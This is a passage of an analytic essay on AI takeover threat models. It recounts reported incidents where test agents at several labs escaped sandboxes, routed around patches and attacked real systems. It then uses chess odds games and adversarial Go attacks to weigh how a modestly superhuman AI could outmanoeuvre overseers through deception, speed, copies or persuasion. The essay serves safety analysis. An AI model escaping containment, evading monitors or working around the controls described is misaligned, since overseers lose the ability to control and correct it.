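Anthropic says its breaches might not have happened if someone had carefully checked beforehand whether the test machines could reach the internet, monitored the runs as they happened, and told the models which systems were off limits. Both Anthropic and its supplier could also have read the records more thoroughly. Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour.

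AISI used detailed network controls in all of its other tests, but not in this one. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and writes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that well-trained models needed this instruction. This is quite similar to the drift Carlucci and colleagues describe, in which a series of reasonable decisions leaves a control weaker than anyone intended.

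OpenAI was running its agents without the safeguards that protect its products. When it later tested its automatic review system on a set of runs from the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI made these measurements itself, after it knew what to look for.

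After almost any accident, someone can name a precaution that would have prevented it, but this proves little unless people had good reason to take that precaution beforehand. AISI had good reason, since it took the same precaution everywhere else, and so did OpenAI after the alarm in June. Anthropic's case is less clear because checking that a machine has no internet connection is an obvious precaution, but Anthropic had no reason to suspect its supplier.

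One episode at OpenAI fits this explanation less well. On 5 and 6 July, the company did apply precautions, blocking the weakness that the agents had used and restricting what they could do with the shared service. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to exchange messages, and they soon reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. This is very close to what Arbital calls a nearest unblocked strategy, though these agents were not superintelligent.

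### Two readings of the record

Someone who thinks lists are futile can argue that AI models already surprise their makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI employ some of the best-informed people in the field, and all three were surprised within a few weeks of each other while testing for dangerous behaviour. If they can't foresee what today's models will do in tests they designed, they are unlikely to foresee what a superintelligence would do in the wider world.

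The other reading is that familiar kinds of action succeeded because people had not taken familiar precautions. Explaining the reported events requires no new idea about what AI can do. Anthropic's models used basic techniques and got in through weak security. On this view, defenders have read the lists of takeover routes but have not practised defending against them, and the remedy is to do so.

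The second reading explains more of what happened. Two of the three organisations had left internet access open, and all three later described measures they already knew how to take. But it explains these failures better than it explains the escape in July, when OpenAI blocked one route and its agents found another. That escape shows how little defenders gain from closing individual openings, even against current models. It doesn't show that broader limits would have failed, because OpenAI applied those only afterwards. On 20 July it cut off all outside network access for that environment, at least at first, and removed the shared service. OpenAI concluded that each safeguard needs others behind it that don't depend on it.

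The companies also disagree about whether the problem lay in the models' aims or in the options people had left them. Anthropic considers its breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, decided that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. This is partly because the incidents differed, since OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier and Anthropic's used access that had been left open. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in its explanation, and it published its account while still arranging for METR to review the incidents.

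The week after OpenAI's disclosure, The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate why the models acted as they did in the worst ones. In July, AISI had not anticipated that an agent would try a software supply chain attack on real people, but in late September it published a test for this behavior based on simulated attacks. The test found that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carries out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models.

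## What chess shows about a weaker side facing a stronger one

The AI agents in those incidents surprised people without being much cleverer than them. Chess players have long faced opponents far better than they are, and writers on AI takeover often use the game to show what facing such an opponent would be like.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, has a rating of about 3700. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. At those ratings, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish, almost certainly from two draws.

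When chess players have equal pieces but differ greatly in skill, people can predict the result but not the moves, as with Deep Blue. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, once compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that going into the details of such a fight was pointless.

But an AI and humanity would not start with equal resources. Chess players have long made unequal matches fair by playing *odds games*, in which the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. These games test how far extra resources can make up for a lack of skill.

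### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a LessWrong post, an amateur describes playing odds games against Stockfish 14. The amateur's rating was roughly 1100, converted from online ratings, though one reader thought that was too high. Stockfish played at Lichess's top level, with about a second to calculate each move. Its estimated rating was 3549, which gave the amateur a nominal chance of about one in 1.3 million with equal pieces.

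When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, each side won about half the games. When it started without a rook, the amateur lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed roughly 30 more to get a win.

The amateur's method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. A full army is therefore worth 39 points, and one without a queen is worth 30. If each side then loses x points in exchanges, the ratio between the armies is

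(39 − x) / (30 − x)

which starts at 1.3 and grows with x. Once all the bishops and knights have gone, x is 12 and the ratio is 1.5. If the rooks go too, it is about 2.1. Exchanges also leave the engine with fewer pieces to set traps with.

Defenders could sometimes do the same to an AI. If a company shuts down a network that an AI agent has been using, both lose the network. The exchange favours the company if its staff can carry on by telephone and the agent can't.

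An extra rook helped much less than two extra bishops, even though the usual count puts them only one point apart. This is because a rook starts in the corner and tends to be most useful late in the game. Until then, the amateur was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms, and the engine had usually won back most of the lead before the extra rook could help. A government with a large army might have the same problem against an AI that did most of its damage before anyone thought to deploy the army.

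An advantage is also worth less to someone who doesn't know how to use it. The post quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, but perhaps 50 among eight-year-olds. Nobody has practised fighting a hostile AI, so people may get less out of their armies and power stations than they expect.

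### An engine built for the handicap

Several readers of the post objected that Stockfish is poor at odds games. It chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so it won't take a small risk to tempt a weak player into a large mistake. A grandmaster playing a beginner would routinely take such risks.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock, paper, scissors. Someone who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be beaten in the long run, but also can't take advantage of an opponent who always plays rock. Switching to paper every time would beat that opponent, but would make the player easy to beat with scissors. Stockfish plays more like the random player, and an engine built for odds games plays more like the one who switches.

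Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that its ordinary networks got much worse as the developers removed more pieces. When the bishops were missing, the network seemed to play as though they were still there. The developers then trained a network specially for odds games, and it played much better.

They also needed a different way of looking ahead. Engines examine large numbers of possible positions before each move, and examining more of them normally makes them stronger. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how often Leela won against a fixed opponent when it started without a queen:

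| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, Leela played worse once it searched beyond a certain depth. Deeper searches found better replies for the opponent, so Leela increasingly played as if it were facing another engine. Joshi's search stops improving the opponent's expected replies after a set number of looks but keeps improving Leela's own moves, so it continues to allow for the opponent's mistakes. The change gained the odds versions of Leela about 150 rating points against people online.

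The chess engine Leela can now give strong players handicaps that most people would have thought hopeless for it. Grandmaster Awonder Liang played 14 games against it with an extra knight and won one, drew seven and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

Some of those games were blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a slower test, in which people had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and played for prize money. Leela started 31 games without a rook against opponents with an average rating of 2166, about a thousand points above the amateur. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, against up to 12 people at once.

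The people who beat it traded pieces to reach winning endgames, much as the amateur had. They had to play extremely well. All the winners scored at least 97 per cent on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some players who scored over 90 per cent still lost.

Time to think helped people a great deal. In blitz games at rook odds, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50, who are far stronger than the players in Jerusalem. Leela's developers estimate from the two sets of results that people play about 600 rating points better in these slow games than in blitz.

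Even so, the very best players can beat Leela at blitz if the handicap is large enough. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed to score half the points, but Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won by 20 to 14 after losing the first day. He had practised by playing many games against the version of Leela that gives up its queen for nothing.

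The statistics from online play are less reliable. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that they are biased in Leela's favour, and one spike in them comes from a single person who played more than a thousand games. But even if the bias is fairly large, a player at the amateur's level would still be expected to lose to Leela at queen odds. According to a reader of the LessWrong post, Kaufman estimated in March 2025 that a person would need a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550 to break even at those odds, and the amateur's rating was 1200.

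The experiment with Stockfish is therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed about how big an advantage people need. The same extra queen was worth far more against an engine that made no attempt to exploit human mistakes than against one that did. An AI planning a takeover would presumably study the people it had to get past. If defenders test themselves only against systems that don't do this, they will overestimate their safety.

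A handicap that is large enough today may also be too small next year. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports a further gain of about 50 points from a larger network in December 2025. Kaufman had already written that there must be limits somewhere, but that "we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were".

### Positions that nobody can win

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who writes the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, thinks those limits would save people. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he imagines playing chess against a superintelligence that is a hundred times smarter than people but starts with only its king and pawns. He says that although he isn't a practised player, he would win easily by exchanging pieces until the superintelligence had nothing left.

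He makes a similar argument about StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. He thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players consistently beat a superintelligence. The superintelligence might think a hundred times faster than they do, but the game would still run at the same speed.

Hoel then describes takeover as a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent has to defeat every nation with its starting resources. He compares this to a game of StarCraft in which the superintelligence has one worker and people's bases cover the whole map. No strategy wins consistently from that position, so he thinks a superintelligence would lose too.

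Hoel is right about the chess position, but his figure for StarCraft is a guess. The main weakness of his argument is that the superintelligence has to fight from the position he gives it. One reader of the LessWrong post argued that someone who is smarter than an opponent but has fewer resources should avoid a fight at first, and should make allies, hide, deceive people and gather resources in secret. Chess doesn't allow any of this, since a player can't delay the game or recruit the other side's pieces. Once Karnofsky's AIs had multiplied, they would no longer be in the position of Hoel's single worker. One of Hoel's readers thought it more likely that people would hand over power voluntarily because the AI made better decisions.

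Hoel also asks how an agent that can't predict next week's weather could conquer the world. Another of his readers answered that the agent could choose a plan that works in any weather. The same answer applies to much of Barak and Edelman's argument about chaos.

However, the AI can still lose while it is getting from the hopeless position to a better one. Any ally it recruits might report it, and the owner of any computer it takes over might notice. Hoel's argument is a good reason for defenders to catch an AI early and keep it short of resources, but not a reason to ignore one that is still weak.

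### Lee's objections

The journalist Timothy Lee thinks chess is a poor model for a conflict with an AI. He gives four reasons in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Understanding AI.

Both chess players can see the whole board, but in the real world people act on incomplete information. Lee points out that battles rarely go as generals plan, because there is so much the generals don't know beforehand. The best reply is that hidden information may help the cleverer side, which is better at guessing what it can't see and at misleading its opponent. The LessWrong experimenter, who is sympathetic to Lee's general view, concedes this. StarCraft players can't see most of the map either, and DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat professionals at it. But hidden information also makes a takeover riskier, because an AI that can't tell who is watching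 might be caught at its first attempt, however good its plan.

The simple rules of chess let an engine calculate many moves ahead. Lee doubts that any intelligence could predict living things, wars or elections in this way, and expects even a superintelligence to need experiments, which are slow and often fail. He sees a tension between the book's argument that nobody can predict what sort of AI a training process will produce and its guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out the secrets of DNA.

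People who defend the comparison reply that skill matters more in a complicated game, because there are more good moves for the weaker player to miss, and the world is far more complicated than chess. This explains why an AI might have good options that people have overlooked, but not how it would find out which of them work, so Lee's point about experiments still stands. An AI that had to experiment would need time and equipment, and people might notice what it was doing.

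Of Lee's objections, odds games can test the one about resources. He thinks a small difference in intelligence can decide a chess game because both players start with the same pieces, whereas a rogue AI would start with far less than governments and large companies have. Leela's ability to beat masters after giving up a rook is a strong but incomplete reply. Leela still loses when the handicap is large enough, and an AI confined to one company's computers might be worse off than a chess player without a queen.

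Lee also points out that scientists such as Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining much political power. They needed governments to turn their ideas into weapons and decoded messages. This shows that brilliant people often depend on others who control the resources. But Fermi and Turing were not trying to take over, and neither could copy himself thousands of times to do the work.

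Finally, Lee observes that anyone facing a chess engine can avoid a humiliating defeat by running another copy of it and playing the copy's moves, which gives them about an even chance of winning. With an extra queen as well, they would almost certainly win. Engine help works so well that Leela's developers refused to pay their blitz prize to anyone they suspected of using it. Lee therefore thinks people should ask whether the best AI will be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best one.

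This is his strongest objection, but like Barak and Edelman's argument, it holds only if the defenders' AIs are on the defenders' side. A chess engine recommends good moves to anyone, but a copy of a rogue AI might not. Lee expects that developers will be able to give copies different goals through further training or instructions. The advice also has to arrive in time. Another reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that a chess engine has to wait for its opponent to move, whereas a fast AI in the real world might act a thousand times before people acted once.

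### Moves that look like mistakes

Yudkowsky expects people facing a superintelligence to lose to strategies they can't understand. Christopher King disagrees in *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* (2023). He argues that when programs overtook people at a game, people could usually understand what the programs were doing and thought it looked stupid. He says chess engines valued the pieces roughly as people had since the eighteenth century, discovered no new openings, and won even though they often played ugly moves.

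King thinks an AI's takeover plan might look stupid too. In his example, someone gets a phone call offering free mayonnaise, follows a few simple instructions, and is soon in a cult breaking into a military armoury in Mexico. People could have tried this themselves, but nobody would have thought it worthwhile.

Leela's odds games have since given reason to doubt his claim about openings, because Leela often chooses pawn structures that even experienced players hardly know. But the games support his main point. When Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, a spectator can see what it is doing and may correctly say that a strong engine would punish the move, but against people the move often helps Leela later.

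A human reviewer could easily miss a plan like this by looking only for signs of great cleverness and dismissing whatever looked foolish. Asking for an explanation of anything unusual would work better, though the reviewer would also have to investigate many harmless oddities.

Chess can't show whether an AI would also have plans that people couldn't understand at all. Unlike the medieval observer looking at an air conditioner, chess players know all the rules, so even an engine's strangest move can't depend on a rule that nobody has discovered.

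### Blind spots

Even an engine that beats everybody can misjudge positions that beginners understand. In a *fortress*, one side has fewer pieces but the other can't break through, so the game is a draw. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives an example in which White's extra pieces can do nothing useful. Stockfish still evaluates the position as winning for White until the game is close enough to the draw for the engine to detect it.

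The Spectator Australia describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish's evaluation showed an almost certain win over Leela. Leela then gave up its queen to reach a position that people can easily assess. Stockfish still won the match. A reader of the post on fortresses explains that Stockfish's developers could probably fix the problem, but fortresses are rare and the extra complexity hasn't been worth it.

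The post concludes that an AI could take over the world even if people were still better at some things. A human opponent can exploit a weakness in Stockfish only by reaching a position where it matters, and Stockfish will nearly always win before then.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level. Even amateurs could beat the new program, but it had learned to steer KataGo into positions where a large ring of KataGo's stones was about to be captured and KataGo failed to detect the danger. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

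The attacking program still won 72 per cent of games even when KataGo had more time and examined ten million positions before each move.

Those games are now several years old, but later attempts to remove the weakness were disappointing. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three remedies:

- They tested versions of KataGo that had practised on examples of the trick. These versions never lost to the original attacker, but after some retraining it won as many as 92 per cent of its games. The retraining took only 8 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defence.
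- They trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81 per cent of its games against it at a moderate search setting.
- They built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and it had the same weakness.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original trick, which people find easy to defend against once somebody explains it. But *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, says that the defences increased the computing power needed to find new attacks. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited the attacks on KataGo as an example of how superhuman programs are imperfect.

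This is the best evidence from games that a much weaker player can beat a stronger one on equal terms. But the researchers had advantages that people might not have against a rogue AI. They could practise against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and the copy did not learn from the games. They could lose thousands of times with no consequence except the computing power used. Developers have similar advantages when they test a model before using it, but they would lose most of them if the model escaped.

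The result is also a reason for caution about using AIs to guard other AIs. A guard that performs very well on average might still have a blind spot that a weaker attacker could find. Training it on known attacks might leave it vulnerable to close variations of them.

### What the comparison depends on

The argument from chess holds only if the difference in skill is large, the contest is complicated enough for that difference to matter, and the weaker side's other advantages are too small to make up for it. In odds games, such advantages are sometimes enough, but even ones that look enormous can fall short if the stronger side knows how its opponents go wrong.

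Other features of chess matter much less. Better players also win at games with hidden information, and an engine's win counts just as much if its moves are inelegant.

People can't use the chess comparison to estimate how large an advantage they would need over an AI. Leela's developers could estimate that a point's worth of pieces equals about 70 rating points because people play against it constantly and can always start another game. There is no similar record of conflicts between AIs and humanity, and collecting one would be impossible if a single loss were final.

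Chess also fixes several things that defenders might be able to choose, such as the opponent's pieces, the time limit, and whether to keep playing. Until an untrusted model escapes, the people running it can limit its resources, take more time, or stop it if something looks wrong. Leela's games suggest that they should give themselves a much bigger advantage than seems necessary and avoid any contest that depends on quick reactions.

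## Whether the argument applies to models slightly better than humans

The case for futility requires people to be nearly sure that the AI will win, even though they are unsure of its moves. The chess engines in these comparisons are usually hundreds of rating points stronger than the people they play, so hardly anyone doubts who would win with equal pieces. A modestly superhuman model would have a smaller lead, so people could be less sure that it would win.

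### How much a lead is worth

Chess players measure a lead with the *Elo system*, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It converts the gap between two players' ratings into an *expected score* for the stronger one, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

If the gap is 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 64 per cent. Larger gaps work out as follows:

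| Gap in rating points | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 36 |
| 200 | 76% | 24 |
| 400 | 91% | 9 |
| 800 | 99% | 1 |

Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two scores by ten, so the ratio is 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800.

An expected score isn't the same as a chance of winning, because it includes draws. Schröder, in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, posted the results of 27,000 games between Stockfish 18 and other engines. Stockfish scored 63.8 per cent, about what a lead of 100 points would give it against a single opponent. But it won only 33 per cent of the games. It drew 62 per cent and lost 5, so its opponents avoided defeat about two-thirds of the time. That matters for the comparison with takeover, because defenders don't have to beat an AI. If it tries to gain power and nothing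 comes of it, people are still in charge. (Top engines draw with each other unusually often, and other kinds of contest may have few draws or none.)

When one top human chess player is rated slightly above another, either can win a match. *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian sports site Sportal.bg, gives the ratings for that year's world championship match. The challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, led the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, by 72 points, which gives him an expected score of about 60 per cent under the rating formula. In 2016 Magnus Carlsen was 81 points ahead of Sergey Karjakin, yet he fell behind late in the match and needed a tie-break to keep his title. The lower-rated player won the title matches of 2010 and 2023.

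### Engines and people

The gap between engines and people is much larger, but nobody knows its exact size. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Carlsen as the top human player in December 2026, with a rating of 2804. Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (15th August)* lists Stockfish 18 at 3827 in a chess variant. With that gap of 1,023 points, Carlsen would expect to score about one point in 360 games. But CCRL (2026), the group of testers Banks belongs to, rated the same engine 4103 at Fischer random chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Against an engine with that rating, Carlsen would expect about one point in 1,770 games.

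Neither calculation is sound, because engines get these ratings by playing other engines and people get theirs by playing other people. The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines, but it would increase the apparent gap between Stockfish and Carlsen by 300. Weaker players also tend to win more often than the formula predicts.

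People can still be confident that Carlsen would lose, because an error of a few hundred points hardly affects the result when the gap is this large. If the true gap were 723 points instead of 1,023, he would still average only about 1.5 points in a hundred games. The same error is serious when the estimated gap is small. If someone estimates that an AI is 100 points ahead of its overseers, and the estimate is 300 points too high, the AI is actually 200 points behind and its expected score is 24 per cent rather than 64.

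No agreed rating exists for a conflict between an AI and the people guarding against it, so nobody can look up the rating gap between the two sides. In 2025, researchers modelled AI oversight as a contest between players with unequal ratings, but ratings from particular games don't measure how a real takeover attempt would go.

### One contest or many

What a small lead is worth also depends on how many contests there are and what happens when the AI loses one. Suppose a takeover requires an AI to win ten contests in a row, and one failure exposes it. If there are no draws and the contests are independent, an AI that is 100 points ahead succeeds with probability

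0.64¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. With a lead of 800 points, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

But if the AI only has to win most of a long series of contests, a small lead is enough. An AI with a 64 per cent chance of winning each of 101 contests will win the majority more than 99 per cent of the time. A company that slowly loses influence to its own AI systems, like the one in Aguirre's story of the slow chief executive, might be in such a series. No single dispute would matter much, and the AI could lose a third of them and still win overall.

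Defenders facing a modestly superhuman model therefore have a strong reason to make failure damaging to it. If they notice a failed attempt and respond, the long series of attempts becomes more like the first case. If they treat each failure as an isolated fault and restart the system, the model can keep its small advantage and use it again.

### Uneven abilities

A single rating works for chess because the better of two players usually beats the same opponents more often. It fails when strengths and weaknesses depend on the opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program. The attacking program beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs can beat the attacking program. No three ratings can fit those results, because the amateurs would have to be rated below KataGo but above a program that beats it.

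Current AI models are uneven in a similar way. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when that tier launched in July 2025. (The scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI, the organisation behind the test, corrected and shortened the problem set in between.) *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems could out-persuade debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

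Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that when OpenAI gave its agents longer research tasks, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful ones that lasted four to eight hours. A model can therefore be better than nearly every mathematician at one kind of problem and still need someone to correct it within a working day.

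None of these results measures the ability to take over. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, and a canvasser's conversation is short. An AI gaining power would have to decide what to do next for weeks or months without correction, and the research results suggest this was still a weakness. But persuasion is still worrying because an AI that can get people to work for it may not need to do the difficult parts itself.

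The effect of uneven abilities on a takeover attempt depends on which abilities the route requires. In this invented example, a model and its overseers are equal on average:

| Ability | Model's lead in rating points | Model's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into software | +400 | 91% |
| Persuasion | +200 | 76% |
| Long-term planning | −300 | 15% |
| Managing physical work | −300 | 15% |

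If some takeover route required only breaking into software, the model would have a 91 per cent chance, treating the expected score as a chance of success. If a route required all four abilities and the chances were independent, its probability of success would be

0.91 × 0.76 × 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.016

or less than 2 per cent. The average is no guide to either figure.

The AI will look for a route that suits it, so its best ability matters more than its average ability. Defenders can try to make every route also require something the AI does badly. For example, they might require a person to go to a building and turn a key before anything irreversible happens. This works only as long as the AI can't substitute one ability for another, for instance by persuading somebody to turn the key.

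### Surprise without superiority

Under Yampolskiy's rough rule, a slightly smarter AI would be only slightly surprising. But Arbital's entry on cognitive uncontainability points out that a system that searches where people find it hard to look can surprise them even if it is less competent overall. The entry suggests that most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things can be viewed this way.

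The evolutionary algorithm that made a radio out of its clock circuit had no understanding of electronics, but it tried arrangements of parts that an engineer would have had no reason to try.

An AI can also surprise people by making a mistake. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were apparently wrong about how their test was marked. Even someone smarter than the agents would not necessarily have predicted that mistake.

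Vingean uncertainty combines being unable to predict a system's moves with expecting it to win. The two go together for Deep Blue only because it is much better at chess than people are. If a system is merely different from people, they may be unable to predict its moves and also have no reason to expect it to win. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, is an extreme case.

Defenders should expect to miss some of the takeover plans of a modestly superhuman model, and even of a weaker one, but that doesn't mean the model will succeed. The argument that planning is futile holds only if the model also has a large lead over defenders, or if a single surprise does so much damage that people can't recover.

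### Speed and numbers

A large lead in speed might matter more than a small lead in quality. Carlsmith points out that an AI could concentrate all its bad actions in a short period, so that overseers respond too late even if they would have recognised every one of them.

Chess gives some idea of how much speed matters. Leela's developers estimated from its odds games that people play about 600 rating points better with plenty of time than in blitz. A 600-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 97 per cent. A person who matched a program in slow games could therefore expect to lose to it almost every time in blitz, if the program played as well as before, even though neither player's understanding of chess had changed.

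The volume of messages can also defeat oversight, even if each one is easy to understand. The roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,170 hours, or about 29 forty-hour weeks.

Many copies can also find ideas that one copy would probably miss. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of thinking of some unusual plan, the chance that at least one of 1,200 copies thinks of it is

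1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

or about 70 per cent. This assumes that the copies think independently. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so the true figure would probably be lower, though giving them different tasks and information would make their ideas more varied.

People can understand these advantages, unlike a superintelligence's best plans, and developers can reduce them while a model is still under their control. They can run fewer copies, or make the model wait for approval before it does anything important. Both measures cost money and take time, but developers who skip them for that reason could lose control to a model that is barely better than they are.

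### Checking an idea and having it

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check that 83 and 97 work in under a minute. Many tasks are similarly easier to check than to do. This gives people hope of overseeing an AI somewhat better than they are, because they could judge its work without being able to produce it themselves.

Checking isn't always easy, however. A definite test exists for the factors of a number, but not for whether a long contract or a new computer network design will turn out to be harmful. The AI may also have tried to make a bad plan look good. Reviewers could refuse anything that nobody can explain, but they would lose some good work. That loss would be very large if they couldn't understand most of the AI's useful ideas, but it might be bearable if only a few were beyond them.

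An AI may also know facts that a reviewer doesn't, as in the air conditioner example. If the model is only modestly superhuman, somebody will know many of those facts, because the model learned them from things people wrote. For example, a chemist and a tax lawyer might each miss the danger in a plan that combines their fields, but recognize it if they reviewed the plan together. Defenders could catch some of these plans by using reviewers from several fields, but this would not work against a superintelligence whose plans relied on facts no human knew.

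### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People can sometimes go further and learn an idea that no human had before. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from inside AlphaZero that did not appear in human play, then tested whether four current or former world chess champions could learn them.

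They had some evidence that such ideas existed. They fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's neural network. Activity in one of the network's later layers varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. They treat these counts as only a rough indication of how many concepts each set of games contains.

To find a particular concept, they used the fact that AlphaZero looks ahead along several lines of play and prefers one of them. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of a worse line. They looked for a vector v, a list of weights on the parts of the network, such that

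v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. Such a vector represents something that is more present in the good plan than in the bad one. (For plans that worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) They took their positions from places where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that it had learned late in its training.

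Schut and colleagues first tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the finished one. They kept a concept only if training on examples of it helped this earlier version with new examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second test, of whether the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, removed 27.1 per cent of the rest and left fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

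In the human experiment, each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

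| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

One puzzle shows the kind of idea they had to learn. The grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakened the black king by drawing the pawn forward, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been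 losing.

The players' comments also suggest that checking a plan is easier than inventing one. After seeing one solution, a player called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". The players could appreciate plans they had failed to find, even though they are among the people most likely to find them.

Schut and colleagues describe the result as only a proof of concept. There were four participants, and no comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson. Scores may have risen because the second set was easier, or because the players had merely learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider the improvement statistically significant, but the evidence is not overwhelming. Scores changed on ten concepts, and if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5 per cent of the time.

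The experiment was also much easier for the learners than a takeover attempt would be. AlphaZero was not hiding anything, and the researchers had selected concepts that another program could learn. The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's own lines and lost nothing by getting a puzzle wrong. Even so, they missed more than half of the puzzles after this study. Overseers would need to learn an AI's ideas before it used them against anyone, and most will not be the best in the world at what the AI is doing.

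The result still suggests that people can understand some plans they couldn't have invented. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because AlphaZero's ideas might fall within their zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not alone. Some superhuman chess ideas apparently do, even though people have almost no chance of beating Stockfish and its rivals. A large lead in performance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people can't understand any of the ideas behind it.

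### What "modestly superhuman" has to mean

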